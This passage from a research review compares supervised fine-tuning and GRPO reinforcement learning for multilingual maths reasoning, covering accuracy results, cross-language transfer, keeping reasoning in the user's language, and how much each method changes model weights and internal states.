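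Huang and colleagues then added an instruction and a reward for using the language of the question. Average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0% after training on German and from 61.3% to 53.9% after training on Chinese. SFT on the same languages had scored 30.6% and 39.8%. Switching languages can therefore explain at most about a third of GRPO's advantage over SFT in these runs. The share may be smaller, because the new reward also halved the weight on correct answers, which could itself have lowered accuracy.

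The gap between SFT and GRPO comes partly from their different training texts. Huang and colleagues used correct answers written by the GRPO-trained model for SFT. The resulting model averaged 66.8% on MGSM, compared with 46.3% for SFT on translated solutions and 71.5% for GRPO. Changing the answers used for SFT therefore closed about four fifths of the gap. The new answers presumably included many in English, so the experiment doesn't separate the quality of the reasoning from the choice of language.

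Huang and colleagues' model improved in nine other languages even though its reward involved only one language at a time, whereas *PolyFact* claims that transfer requires a reward linking the languages. Maths and factual recall may differ, however, because a method for solving equations works in any language, while a model that learns a name in Arabic must still produce its Korean form to answer in Korean.

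Huang and colleagues measured how far training moved the model's final-layer states, and concluded that GRPO transfers better when it preserves the structure the model acquired in pretraining. The distance between the average states before and after training was smallest for GRPO on German (1.75) and largest for GRPO on English (2.26). But the model trained on German with the language reward moved less (1.91) than the English one and was less accurate (52.0% against 55.7%). A second measure of the shift ranged only from 41.2 to 41.7 across all five models. Huang and colleagues report neither measure for SFT, so these results can't explain why GRPO transferred better than SFT. They also report no counts of language-selective neurons or heads.

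### Keeping the reasoning in the user's language

A model that reasons in English can be accurate, but users who don't read English will find its reasoning hard to check. Qi, Chen and colleagues found in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that even advanced reasoning models often revert to English, and that making them use another language lowers their accuracy. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this loss by using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

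They translated more than 2.5 million English problems, with their reasoning and answers, into German, French, Italian and Spanish. They trained a separate copy of each model on each language. After SFT came a variant of GRPO on 20,000 maths prompts, with a reward for correct answers and smaller rewards for the right language and format. The table gives average scores on six tests in the target language:

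| Language | SmolLM3-3B: base → SFT → GRPO | OpenThinker3-7B: base → SFT → GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 → 55.8 → 63.7 | 59.9 → 42.6 → 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 → 64.6 → 70.2 | 63.3 → 44.2 → 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 → 62.5 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 51.7 → 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 → 60.9 → 61.8 | 67.9 → 45.4 → 58.7 |

Neither base model reasoned in the target language. After SFT, between 73% and 97% of the reasoning was in that language, and after GRPO all of it was. The GRPO models matched or beat the base models in German and Italian but stayed below them in Spanish and French. The GRPO models' prompts included an instruction that the base and SFT models' prompts lacked, which may account for part of the recovery.

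*Budget Alignment* reports a similar pattern with much less data. SFT on 817 examples was enough to make a model reason almost entirely in French or Spanish, and GRPO then recovered accuracy on difficult tests without the model reverting to English.

In these studies GRPO always started from the SFT model, so they don't compare the two as alternatives. They do show that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause the move to English seen in Huang and colleagues' experiment. When the model already reasoned in German and was rewarded for staying in German, the same kind of algorithm preserved its German reasoning. A shift towards English neurons in one GRPO run could also depend on the starting model and the reward.

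### How much each method changes a model

Studies outside multilingual research generally find that SFT changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) compared the weights at 20 checkpoints of each kind of training and found much larger updates from SFT, especially in the middle layers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared the models' outputs and found that SFT on maths changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the question, whereas reinforcement learning changed only a few relevant ones.

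The first version of *ReasonXL*, from April 2026, reported a similar result for languages. According to its abstract, reinforcement learning changed the model's behaviour more than SFT did while changing the weights less, and a bottleneck in the early layers determined the language. The later version drops this analysis, so these findings are best treated as a lead for further work.

*PolyFact*'s neuron results show the opposite pattern, with GRPO moving the selected neurons and SFT barely moving them. One possible reason is the number of updates. Another is that *PolyFact* set the penalty for departing from the starting model to zero, which allowed GRPO to drift further. But the results needn't conflict, because LAPE can miss large weight changes and detect small ones. Measuring weights, activation rates and the damage from deactivation in the same pair of models would show which explanation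 is right.

Removing language-specific states is a more direct way to study their role. *When Less Language is More* (2025) identified directions in the internal states that carry language-specific information and suppressed them while the model was solving problems. This improved multilingual reasoning as much as SFT or reinforcement learning did, and sometimes more. Intervening in the lower and middle layers gave the best balance between better reasoning and coherent text. This is evidence that language-specific information can interfere with reasoning, so a training method that reduced it in those layers could plausibly help. It doesn't show that GRPO works this way. Applying the same intervention to a model before and after GRPO would test that, because suppressing these directions should help less if training had already reduced their influence.
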